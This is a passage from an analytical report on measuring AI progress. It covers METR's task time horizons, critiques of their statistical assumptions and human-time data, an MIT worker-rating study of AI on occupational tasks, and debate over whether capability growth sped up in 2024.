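| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

With the added tasks, older systems' horizons fell and newer ones' rose, so measured progress was faster. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The two estimates used slightly different sets of systems, and the new one is within the old one's confidence interval. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a somewhat different mix of difficulty. It had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, so widening the set also slightly changed what the horizon measured.

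Adding more long tasks made the horizon estimates more precise. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. However, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates of how long the rest would take them.

Within weeks the new set was nearly saturated too. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Cotra had expected the best system to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 reached half that in February. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's first estimate as about 14.5 hours, made before METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the penalty that keeps a fit away from extreme values. According to METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, the correction cut recent systems' horizons by up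 to 20% but affected older ones less. When a system fails few of the available tasks, the estimated task length at which its success rate drops to 50% depends heavily on the choice of statistical model.

By June 2026, METR could no longer put an upper limit on what the best systems could do. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 that month, METR ran the system on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find the system's limits. Such tasks are expensive to make, because timing just two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work.

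The November 2026 update added much longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and that public systems reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, AI systems usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

Comparing this 27 hours directly with Opus 4.6's 12 would be misleading, because a growth rate is only reliable if it comes from systems tested on the same tasks. The two figures imply a doubling time of almost eight months, whereas at 3.6 months a 12-hour horizon in February would have become nearly 70 hours by November. Growth may look slower because the new tasks are harder for AI than old ones of the same length, or because the 12-hour estimate was too high. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, a 3.6-month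 doubling time gives about 30 hours.

### Is every tenfold increase equally large?

METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale for human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 looks as big as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This represents capability fairly only if each tenfold increase in human time makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using the 228 tasks of version 1.1 and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty largely from which systems could solve it, much as Epoch AI does with benchmarks, and fitted a flexible curve to show how difficulty changes with human time.

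The curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In METR's set, a typical 25-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. A system therefore needs a much smaller gain in capability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their models to four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every family. They scored the predictions in 12 ways. Both of their models did better on all 12 than a straight-line method that METR had tried, and that method did better than METR's published one on 11. Much of the improvement was for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the estimates for some of these systems moved outside METR's original 95% intervals.

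The flat stretch may also explain why the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by more than half in version 1.1. If a system's success rate is close to 50% on all tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, a few extra failures can move the 50% point a long way.

METR learns much less from running a system eight times on one long task than it would from running it once on each of eight long tasks, because the results of repeated attempts are correlated. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the attempts were independent, a system's runs on a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%.

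Nguyen and Fithian then plotted the systems' estimated capabilities without converting them to hours. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's original chart, and closer to it than their own improved time horizons were. METR's chart therefore seems to track capability on these tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

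METR now has a capability index too, the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues describe in an appendix to the November update. An index such as the ECI can combine tests even if nobody has timed people doing them, but a time horizon is easier to relate to actual work.

Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty might level off or climb steeply for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the upper end of the range they studied. If it levels off, time horizons could rise sharply with little gain in capability. If it climbs steeply, they could stall while AI keeps improving.

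### Errors in the human times

Errors in the human times are another concern. METR's calculation treats each task's length as exactly known, but Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the lengths in version 1.1 are expert values, used where METR had no valid human measurement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating the lengths as uncertain. The horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14%, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

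The horizons themselves were less stable. They rose by 28–47% when ErnestScribbler took failed human attempts into account. In the original study, only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. If two people finish a task in 3 hours and two others give up after 8, METR records 3 hours, which is too short for a typical skilled person. ErnestScribbler also tested a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people, which moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This would put a 12-hour horizon between about 5 and 28 hours.

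Growth rates are more reliable because an error that changes all task lengths by the same factor cancels out. If every task really takes twice as long as METR recorded, every system's horizon doubles and the time between doublings stays the same. But an error that differs between short and long tasks could bias the growth rate. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility, which the available data can't rule out, that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. The recorded lengths of long tasks would then be too short, and horizons would really be growing faster than METR estimates.

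An error of this kind may have affected Kwa and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 systems on METR's own tasks. The human times for SWE-bench were estimates for an engineer who already knew the code. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates understated how long an outsider would need, especially on the easier tasks. That would make early systems' horizons look too short and growth too fast.

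### Do developers train for the test?

The blog post *How to game the METR plot* argues that the trend may follow almost automatically from how METR builds its chart. METR mainly adds systems it expects to set records, developers are trying to improve at this kind of task, and with a logistic curve, each additional task solved raises the horizon. The 2025 suite also had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best systems advanced that year, so a few extra successes there could change the measured horizon a lot.

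The mathematical part of this argument is weak. METR's curves convert success rates into horizons, but they don't determine how quickly new systems arrive or how many more tasks each one solves. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR doesn't use release dates to fit the curves. If developers had stopped improving their systems in 2024, the same equation would have produced a flat line.

The argument about training is harder to answer. Developers can use reinforcement learning on tasks much like METR's, because a program can score the results. A system might then improve greatly at self-contained programming problems but much less at ordinary software work. Horizons would still grow exponentially, but they would be a poor guide to general capability.

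Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. AI systems did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, which suggests that progress wasn't confined to the tidiest problems. But a program could score even METR's messier tasks, so developers could have trained on tasks like them too.

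METR has found similar trends in other benchmarks. A critic of its chart, replying to readers of the publication Transformer, considers this weak support for it. Many of those benchmarks rely on guesses of how long tasks take humans, and the critic says that AI companies train heavily for all of them. If so, the benchmarks agree partly because they share errors.

A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues gave AI agents real tasks from METR's own codebase, and compared how long the tasks took outside contractors and the code's maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The agents performed as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. A task that takes a newcomer an hour might take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes, so a system with a one-hour horizon could save an experienced employee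 much less than an hour.

### Tasks that a program cannot mark

Work that can't be checked automatically is a better test of generality, because developers can't easily train for it. METR had begun to use such tasks before its November update. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 included Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, later that month, included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments.

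Strong results on software tasks don't guarantee good judgement. In June, Mythos 5 solved problems that no public system had solved before, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult software tasks.

In its November update, METR tested judgement that matters for automating AI research. AI systems did poorly at designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, but they had improved. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR staff still found none of the designs useful, so the bar must be lower than producing an evaluation they would want to use.

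These ratings show improvement, but they can't show whether judgement is improving as fast as programming. The distance from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no unit, so it can't be converted into a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Nobody has shown that the tenfold yearly growth on checkable tasks extends to judgement.

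Measuring difficulty in hours may not work at all for some skills. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried the method on video understanding, the time people needed was only weakly related to whether AI succeeded. Other researchers found a similarly weak relationship across a broad range of paid work.

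## Worker ratings of AI on 3,000 occupational tasks: sudden or gradual gains

The time people need for a task predicts AI success well on METR's tasks, which are mostly software problems that a program can mark, but much less well in ordinary office work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues from the MIT group FutureTech had American workers rate AI answers to more than 3,000 tasks from their own occupations. In the first results, published in April from 17,205 ratings, success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. The researchers concluded that AI is improving gradually at nearly all such work, rather than suddenly mastering one set of tasks after another.

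### What the workers rated

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, which divides jobs into 18,786 tasks. GPT-4 picked the 11,768 for which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote several scenarios of about 150 words for each task, and checked that they needed only a written answer and contained all the necessary information. In one 5-minute scenario, a restaurant's till has failed and a waiter must write three bills by hand, with happy-hour discounts and two tax rates. In a one-week scenario, a training specialist designs a nine-month programme for future supervisors.

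Forty-one AI models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered the scenarios. They ranged from the small Llama 2-7B to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. All received the same prompt, with a limit of 700 words.

The raters came from Prolific, an online survey platform, and needed at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each confirmed that a scenario was realistic, estimated how long the work would take, and scored five answers from 1 to 9 without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits as "minimally sufficient". An 8 meant average quality and a 9 superior quality. Mertens and colleagues count a score of 7 or more as success, and 60% of the answers reached it. One bad answer to the restaurant scenario listed $6 instead of $3 for half a plate of discounted calamari.

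### Waves, tides and the slope of the curve

The analysis uses the same kind of S-shaped curve as METR's:

P(success) = σ(a − β log₁₀ T)

T is the time a person needs to do a task, and the slope β is how much the log-odds of success fall when a task gets ten times longer. The value of a rises as AI systems improve, and β determines how that affects individual tasks.

In a "crashing wave", the slope is steep. A system nearly always succeeds at tasks well below its 50% horizon and nearly always fails at tasks well above it, so success on tasks of a given length rises quickly as the horizon passes that length. In a "rising tide", the slope is shallow, and success improves slowly on tasks of every length at once. In MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens compares the two to standing on a beach, where a wave knocks a few people over while a tide rises around everyone.

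When the horizon grows tenfold, success on a task at the old horizon rises from 50% to 57% if the slope is 0.3, and to 88% if the slope is 2. When the horizon doubles, success rises to 52% with a slope of 0.3 and 65% with a slope of 2.

The slope also affects how fast average performance grows. Suppose a job consists of three tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 2.5 hours and 25 hours:

| 50% horizon | Slope 2: success on 2.5-hour task | Slope 2: average of all three | Slope 0.3: success on 2.5-hour task | Slope 0.3: average of all three |
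|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 12% | 21% | 43% | 43% |
| 2.5 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25 hours | 88% | 79% | 57% | 57% |
| 250 hours | 98% | 95% | 65% | 64% |

A thousandfold increase in the horizon adds only 21 points to the average with the shallow slope, compared with 74 with the steep slope. With the steep slope, most of the gain at any moment comes from tasks near the horizon. The average treats the three tasks as interchangeable, but a job that can't be finished without the 25-hour task would depend more on that one.

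### Fast-growing horizons, slow-growing success

The April slope was 0.31, so a task with a 60% chance of success would have a 52% chance if it were ten times longer. For the chance of success to fall from 80% to 20%, a task would have to become almost 900 million times longer, compared with 24 times longer if the slope were 2.

Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, as the rising-tide picture predicts. But large models did better than small ones mainly on short tasks.

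Mertens and colleagues estimate that leading systems succeeded at about 50% of tasks lasting 3 to 4 hours in the second quarter of 2024, and at about 65% by the third quarter of 2025. The task length at which systems succeed half the time doubled every 3.8 months, with a 90% interval of 2.9 to 4.6. That is ninefold growth a year, at least as fast as METR's estimates for the period. Yet the success rate on tasks of a given length rose by only 8 to 11 percentage points a year, so people who agree on the doubling time can still disagree about how quickly AI is changing work.

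In July, Mertens and colleagues published a revision with over three times as many ratings of the same 41 models:

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Ratings | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| Slope, all models | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Yearly rise in log-odds of success, leading models | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Doubling time of horizon | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Projected success on most tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

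The new headline figures are success rates of about 60% on 1.5-hour tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. For a 3.5-hour task, the revised equation gives roughly 57% and 69% in those quarters. The doubling time fell by more than a quarter, mostly because the new curve is flatter; success rates were rising only slightly faster. When the curve is nearly horizontal, a small rise in success rates greatly increases the task length at which the success rate is 50%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

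For the same reason, the level of the horizon is hard to estimate precisely. The April paper gives 3 to 4 hours for the second quarter of 2024, but the trend behind its projection starts at about 9 hours. That gap corresponds to a difference of only about four percentage points in success on a 3.5-hour task. Requiring average quality instead of minimal sufficiency cut that quarter's horizon from three hours to nine minutes.

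The projection assumes that the odds of success grow by a constant factor each year, about 1.45 in the April version. A task with a 50% success rate in 2024 would reach 86% after five years (odds of about 6 to 1) and 98% after ten (about 40 to 1). Near-perfect work therefore takes much longer to reach than good work. The July projection looks more optimistic mainly because it runs a year further. Extending April's trend to 2030 gives about 85–96%.

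Mertens and colleagues call their projections an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow. METR's software results show no sign of a slowdown yet. The estimated doubling time got shorter during 2026, although METR also changed its tasks.

### Is a good answer the same as a finished job?

The choice of scenarios favours AI because the survey leaves out tasks that can't be put into a 150-word prompt, such as those that require opening files, using a company's software or negotiating with a colleague over several days. AI has been weaker at some of this work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons on computer-use tests were growing at about the usual pace but were roughly two years behind those on more intellectual tasks. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view*, which announced the April results,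 acknowledges findings that AI was failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

Some scenarios also require less than the job involves. In one 30-minute example, a teacher helps a student revise an essay over a video call, but the AI model only has to outline how it would run the session. If a worker estimates the time needed for the real job but rates a 700-word plan, the curve may be too flat, because a plan for a week's work isn't necessarily much harder to write than a plan for an hour's. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit could instead have hurt performance on long tasks, which would make the curve steeper. However, 84% of answers were under 600 words, which addresses the concern about the word limit but not the one about scenarios that only required a description of the work.

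Unlike automatic checks, human ratings can cover work with no single right answer. But a reader can miss a mistake that would make a program crash, and mistakes may be easier to miss in long, complicated tasks. The raters also saw no human-written answers for comparison. A 60% success rate would be close to human performance if they would have sent back a third of their colleagues' work for edits, but well below it if they would have accepted nearly all of that work.

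"Minimally sufficient" is a low standard for much professional work. On the April curves, AI has a 60% chance of giving a sufficient answer on a typical 2.5-hour task, a 49% chance of giving one that is at least average and a 26% chance of giving a superior one. Thompson (2026) argues in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI* that firms also compare AI's cost with a worker's, so even a superior answer doesn't mean that a company will use AI.

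The sample in the April version also over-represented white-collar occupations and jobs with slightly lower pay, and Mertens and colleagues suspect that occupations that are hard to survey may also be hard to automate. Success rates ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in installation, maintenance and repair, but the 73% covers only the written parts of those jobs.

The newest models in the survey date from August 2025 and answered a single prompt, whereas leading systems in late 2026 can work for hours with files and software. The July trend predicts about 81% success on 1.5-hour tasks for systems released in November 2026. Researchers could test that prediction by having workers rate the new systems on the old scenarios.

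### Why METR's curves are steeper

Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's 2025 data and got a slope of 1.08, four times their own July figure. METR's curves for individual systems are steeper still. Their 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which implies a slope of about 1.8 to 2.3.

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. METR's set includes tasks that take people a few seconds, which AI almost always gets right, but removing the shortest tasks only reduced the slope from 1.08 to 0.99. Workers' time estimates are rough, and errors in them flatten the curve, but the estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Combining many models in one curve can also flatten it, but the curves for individual models were shallow too.

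Random errors in the ratings could also have flattened the slope, but near the 50% point, about three quarters of the ratings would have to be coin tosses to lower it from 1.08 to 0.27.

In the July data, computer and mathematical occupations had a slope of 0.29, close to the overall figure, so the difference isn't simply between software and other work. Their tasks include, for example, training colleagues to use a new login system, which is very different from fixing a bug. The type of task therefore seems to matter more than the industry.

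Mertens and colleagues suggest a mechanism in which a task has N critical steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. They assume that N = N₀T^γ, where T is the task's length and γ determines how quickly critical steps accumulate as tasks get longer. In their model, the slope is γ divided by the spread in how many steps a system completes before failing. If γ is 1 for METR's tasks, a task ten times longer has ten times as many critical steps. With the same spread, a slope a quarter as steep means a γ of 0.25, so a task ten times longer has only 1.8 times as many. This is plausible, since an early mistake can ruin a whole program, while one weak paragraph rarely ruins a training plan. But nobody has counted the critical steps in either set of tasks, and a larger spread would also flatten the curve.

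Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in METR's data for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. This explains little of the disagreement, because most of the tasks that workers rated take between 20 minutes and 10 hours.

METR does not appear to have replied to the study directly, but it doesn't present its results as a law for all work. It warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that horizons probably vary greatly between fields, and that most jobs involve other people and goals that no algorithm can score. Both slopes could be right for the tasks they were measured on. If so, applying METR's steep curve to office work would make the forecast changes too sudden, and applying the workers' shallow curve to programming would make them too gradual.

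A shallow curve also doesn't prove that AI improves gradually at any particular task. Suppose there are 100 tasks that take three hours each, and AI goes from always failing to always succeeding at each one on a different date. If it masters 15 of them in a year, average success might rise from 50% to 65%. That looks gradual, but the change is sudden for the people who do those 15 tasks. METR's data show signs of this all-or-nothing performance, since a system's repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

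Mertens and colleagues have evidence against sudden gains in one whole field at a time, because newer models improved by similar amounts in most groups of occupations. Their survey is much less informative about single tasks, because each scenario had answers from only five of the 41 models, and one person scored all five.

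## The 2024 speed-up: faster progress or a change in the measure

The worker survey's projections assume that AI improves at a constant pace. Two longer records, the ECI and METR's time horizon, suggest that the pace roughly doubled in 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models that year, and developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning. But many hard new benchmarks in mathematics and programming also appeared in 2024, so part of the apparent speed-up could come from the change in tests.

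### The bend in both measures

Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines, joined at a bend, to the capability scores of systems that set records on release. The best fit put the bend in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. This fell just short of the ratio of 2 they required to declare an acceleration. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the bend moved to mid-2024 and the ratio fell to about 1.7.

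Growth in time horizons sped up by a similar amount. Kwa and colleagues noted in 2025 that the doubling time might have dropped from seven months to four during 2024. Using more systems, METR later put the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days on its original tasks and 89 days on the wider set in version 1.1, compared with 196 days for the period since 2019. The speed-up appears on both sets of tasks, but its size depends on which set is used. Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability into time horizons gives doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months for the index's two slopes.

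The date of the speed-up is less certain. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) gives doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which would put most of the change in 2025.

April 2024 is also five months before the first reasoning models came out. This gap could be a side effect of fitting a line that can change slope but can't jump. Suppose capability rises by 6 ECI points a year, jumps by 3 points when reasoning models arrive in September 2024, and then rises by 14 points a year. The later line, extended backwards, meets the earlier one between four and five months before the jump, and a fit that allows only one change in slope would tend to place the change there.

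### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether an accelerating curve predicts new results better than a straight line does. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The candidate curves ran from constant progress to a singularity:

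| Curve | Formula | How the measure grows |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Same gain every year |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | One line, with at most one bend | Pace can change once |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Pace rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by the same amount every year |
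| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Pace rises, at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Pace multiplies by the same factor every year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Reaches infinity at time t₀ |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data only and measured how far its predictions for the following six months were from the actual results. It then added the next data point, refitted the curve, and repeated this to the end of the record. A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so the test scored curves only on their predictions. Epoch AI ran the test on four versions of each dataset, including one with only record-setting systems and one with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another version filled in values for every day between releases, so that a busier release schedule wouldn't look like faster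 progress.

Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, whichever version it used. Across the three, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started above the non-reasoning trend and then improved two to three times as fast.

The WeirdML index showed no speed-up, since a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML allows a system only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working under such limits. A real speed-up could also have gone undetected, because the index includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

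The label "reasoning" covers several changes that came within a few months. Systems began to write out long chains of reasoning, and developers used more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. Splitting systems by this label can't show which change mattered most.

### Why no single growth law wins

On each of the three accelerating measures, several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the reasoning split. They barely differ over a few months. For example, a line might rise by 14 ECI points a year, while a curve starts at the same rate but its rate increases by 2 points a year every year. After six months, the line has risen 7 points and the curve 7.25. That gap of 0.25 points is much smaller than the uncertainty in a leading system's score, which is about 3 points either way. After five years, the line has risen 70 points and the curve 95.

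The blog post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found the same problem in METR's task results. Four trends in ability fitted the version 1.1 data about equally well: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. The average forecast date for the first system with a one-month time horizon was September 2028 under the straight line, January 2028 under the power law and November 2027 under the quadratic. The curve that levels off almost never reached that horizon.

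A fifth version, with a singularity at an unknown date, produced nearly the same range of dates that its author had assumed, so the data contained almost no information about when a singularity might come. The data did provide evidence against slowing growth, because the power law allowed growth either slower or faster than exponential, and the fit favoured growth at least as fast as exponential.

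### How often would the method raise a false alarm?

Ho and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had sped up. A typical simulation had 600 AI systems released over ten years and 30 benchmarks that got harder at a steady pace. Each system was tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers dropped scores below 5% or above 95%. Simulated capability began to rise twice as fast at the start of 2027. The program used only the scores to estimate capabilities. It then fitted a bent line to the estimates and flagged a speed-up if the later slope was steep enough relative to the earlier one.

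When noise was moderate and every system sped up, the program detected the doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all systems accelerated than when a quarter of them did, and the size of the acceleration made little difference.

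The program also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations without any acceleration, and the rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If the method never misses a real change, an alarm should raise the probability that progress has just sped up from 10% to only about 23%, or from 50% to 72%.

The 2024 bend has better support than an alarm of this kind. It was followed by more than a year of later results, and Epoch AI's prediction test also supported a change of pace. But the simulated benchmarks got harder at a constant rate, and the real ones changed in character around the time of the bend.

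### Lewis's argument that the tests changed

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this change could have produced the bend in both measures. He starts from the premise that any claim about speed needs an interval scale, on which equal steps in the number mean equal steps in the thing measured, as with degrees of temperature. Ranking models isn't enough to establish acceleration, because a ranking doesn't give the size of the gaps between them. For example, we can know that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o better than GPT-4, without knowing which gap is larger.

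The sizes of the gaps between ECI scores depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes. IQ scores have the same weakness because test designers fit them to a bell curve. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because of that choice.

Lewis considers this a fairly small problem on its own. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the systems' simple rank order, so another reasonable curve would not change the broad trend. He is more worried that benchmarks and AI systems develop together, because designers write new benchmarks to separate the systems of the day. If each new benchmark were only slightly harder than the last but much better at separating close competitors, scores could keep climbing quickly while capability stalled. Researchers can use the statistical model to distinguish this from real progress only if they assume that every benchmark has the same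 curve, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the results determine only the order of the systems.

Many benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 on, just as reasoning models arrived. Lewis calculates that their slopes average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks, or about twice if he removes the penalty that Epoch AI's method puts on large values. He suspects that the new tests tilted the general scale towards the skills the new systems were best at.

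Lewis makes a parallel argument about METR's tasks, which come mainly from two suites, one of very short tasks that take people half a minute or less and one of longer tasks. A long task is roughly a chain of short ones, which magnifies small differences in reliability. If a task has ten steps, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises the chance of finishing from 35% to 60%. The longer suite should therefore separate systems more sharply, and steady progress would seem to speed up as systems moved from the short suite to the longer one. He finds that the share of tasks solved does start rising faster once it passes about 25%, roughly where the short suite ends.

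As further evidence that the suites behave differently, he points to an odd result for Claude Opus 4.6. If the data are changed so that the model passes every short task it failed, its estimated horizon falls by about a quarter, because the best-fitting curve becomes steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. If both measures join easier and harder tests in this way, they could agree about 2024 because they share a distortion, not because they independently confirm the speed-up.

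### How much of the bend can the tests explain?

Ho and colleagues' own checks support Lewis's point about the assumed curve. They replaced the S-shape with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores just as well (an R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-shape). The data don't determine the spacing of the scale, so someone can always choose a spacing that removes the 2024 speed-up.

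From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, capability rose by 0.88 units. At the pace before the bend, it would have risen by 0.44 units, about the difference between Claude 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anyone who denies the speed-up therefore has to hold that the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was about as large as the one from Claude 2.0 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experienced users could reasonably reject that claim, since Lewis accepts that people can often rank gaps even without a proper scale.

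However, the index doesn't always match users' impressions. It puts the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1, yet many people found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step less noticeable, and that the early scores are unreliable.

The index estimates each benchmark's slope and allows for it, so sharper benchmarks can create a bend only if those estimates are wrong. Suppose the newer benchmarks are twice as steep as the older ones, as in Lewis's calculation without the penalty, but the index estimates them to be only 1.5 times as steep. Capability gaps measured on the newer benchmarks would then be about a third too large, and correcting them would reduce the speed-up from 1.95 times to roughly 1.5 times. This estimate is crude because every score affects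 every slope, but it suggests that the error could account for about half of the acceleration.

A tilt towards reasoning skills is harder to rule out. Ho and colleagues refitted the model to 100 random selections of benchmarks, and in 95% of them the average yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units. But a random selection keeps much the same mix of older and newer tests, so it doesn't address Lewis's point. Ho and colleagues also compared benchmarks from 2024 onwards that AI companies publish results for with ones the companies ignore. Systems scored only 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Preparing for famous tests seems to explain little of the speed-up, but both groups could still lean towards reasoning.

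OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, from September 2024, scored 2.16. That is higher than the 2.09 scored by GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model OpenAI released in February 2025. Stretching or squeezing the scale can't change which score is higher, so on these benchmarks reasoning models reached GPT-4.5's level at least five months sooner than non-reasoning models.

The lack of a bend in WeirdML fits both accounts. Lewis would expect no bend in a single benchmark with a fairly low slope, and Epoch AI would expect none where developers haven't directed their training. Lewis notes that only one benchmark in the mathematics index dates from before 2024, and that its slope is 30–40% lower than the others'. He thinks the bend in the mathematics index may be smaller than in the ECI, as his account would predict, but admits he could be seeing what he wants to see.

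The explanation for METR's bend is weaker, because progress changed pace among systems that had already left the short suite behind. These are METR's estimates on the version 1.1 tasks:

| System | Release | Time horizon | Average doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 27 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 2.6 months |
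| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 3.7 months |

GPT-4's horizon was already several times longer than any task in the short suite. If growth had been steady from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, GPT-4o's horizon would have been about 25 minutes, but the interval around its estimate runs from 3 to 10 minutes. The short tasks still have some influence on these estimates, because METR fits one curve to all of a system's results. Even so, the change of suite is a poor explanation for the speed-up, which happened mostly after systems' horizons had passed the length of the short tasks.

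Nguyen and Fithian found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the twelvefold gap in minutes between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may overstate the gain in capability. The later rise from 60 to 320 minutes is outside that easier range, and its doubling time of 3.7 months is still about half the long-run figure of seven months.

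The evidence for a real speed-up in programming and mathematics is good. The claim that the pace doubled is much weaker, because the ratio depends on the scale and on how well researchers have estimated the slopes. It is even more doubtful that general capability sped up, because three of Epoch AI's four measures consist largely of the checkable tasks that reinforcement learning suits best.

### A straight line and an exponential can be the same trend

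The ECI's chart looks like a fairly straight climb, while time horizons in hours rise more and more steeply. Lewis argues that the two charts show essentially the same trend on different scales. Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability C into a time horizon, e^(3.69C − 4.58), is exponential. Epoch AI fitted its eight curves to the logarithm of the horizon, so it was looking for acceleration beyond ordinary exponential growth.

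The pattern appears even in METR's raw scores, where the share of tasks that the best systems solve rose in a roughly straight line until 2024 and in a steeper one afterwards. Lewis finds that each additional six percentage points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. This is about what one would expect if the tasks were spread evenly over doublings of length, since there are about 16 doublings between 2 seconds and 30 hours, and each would contain about 6% of the tasks.

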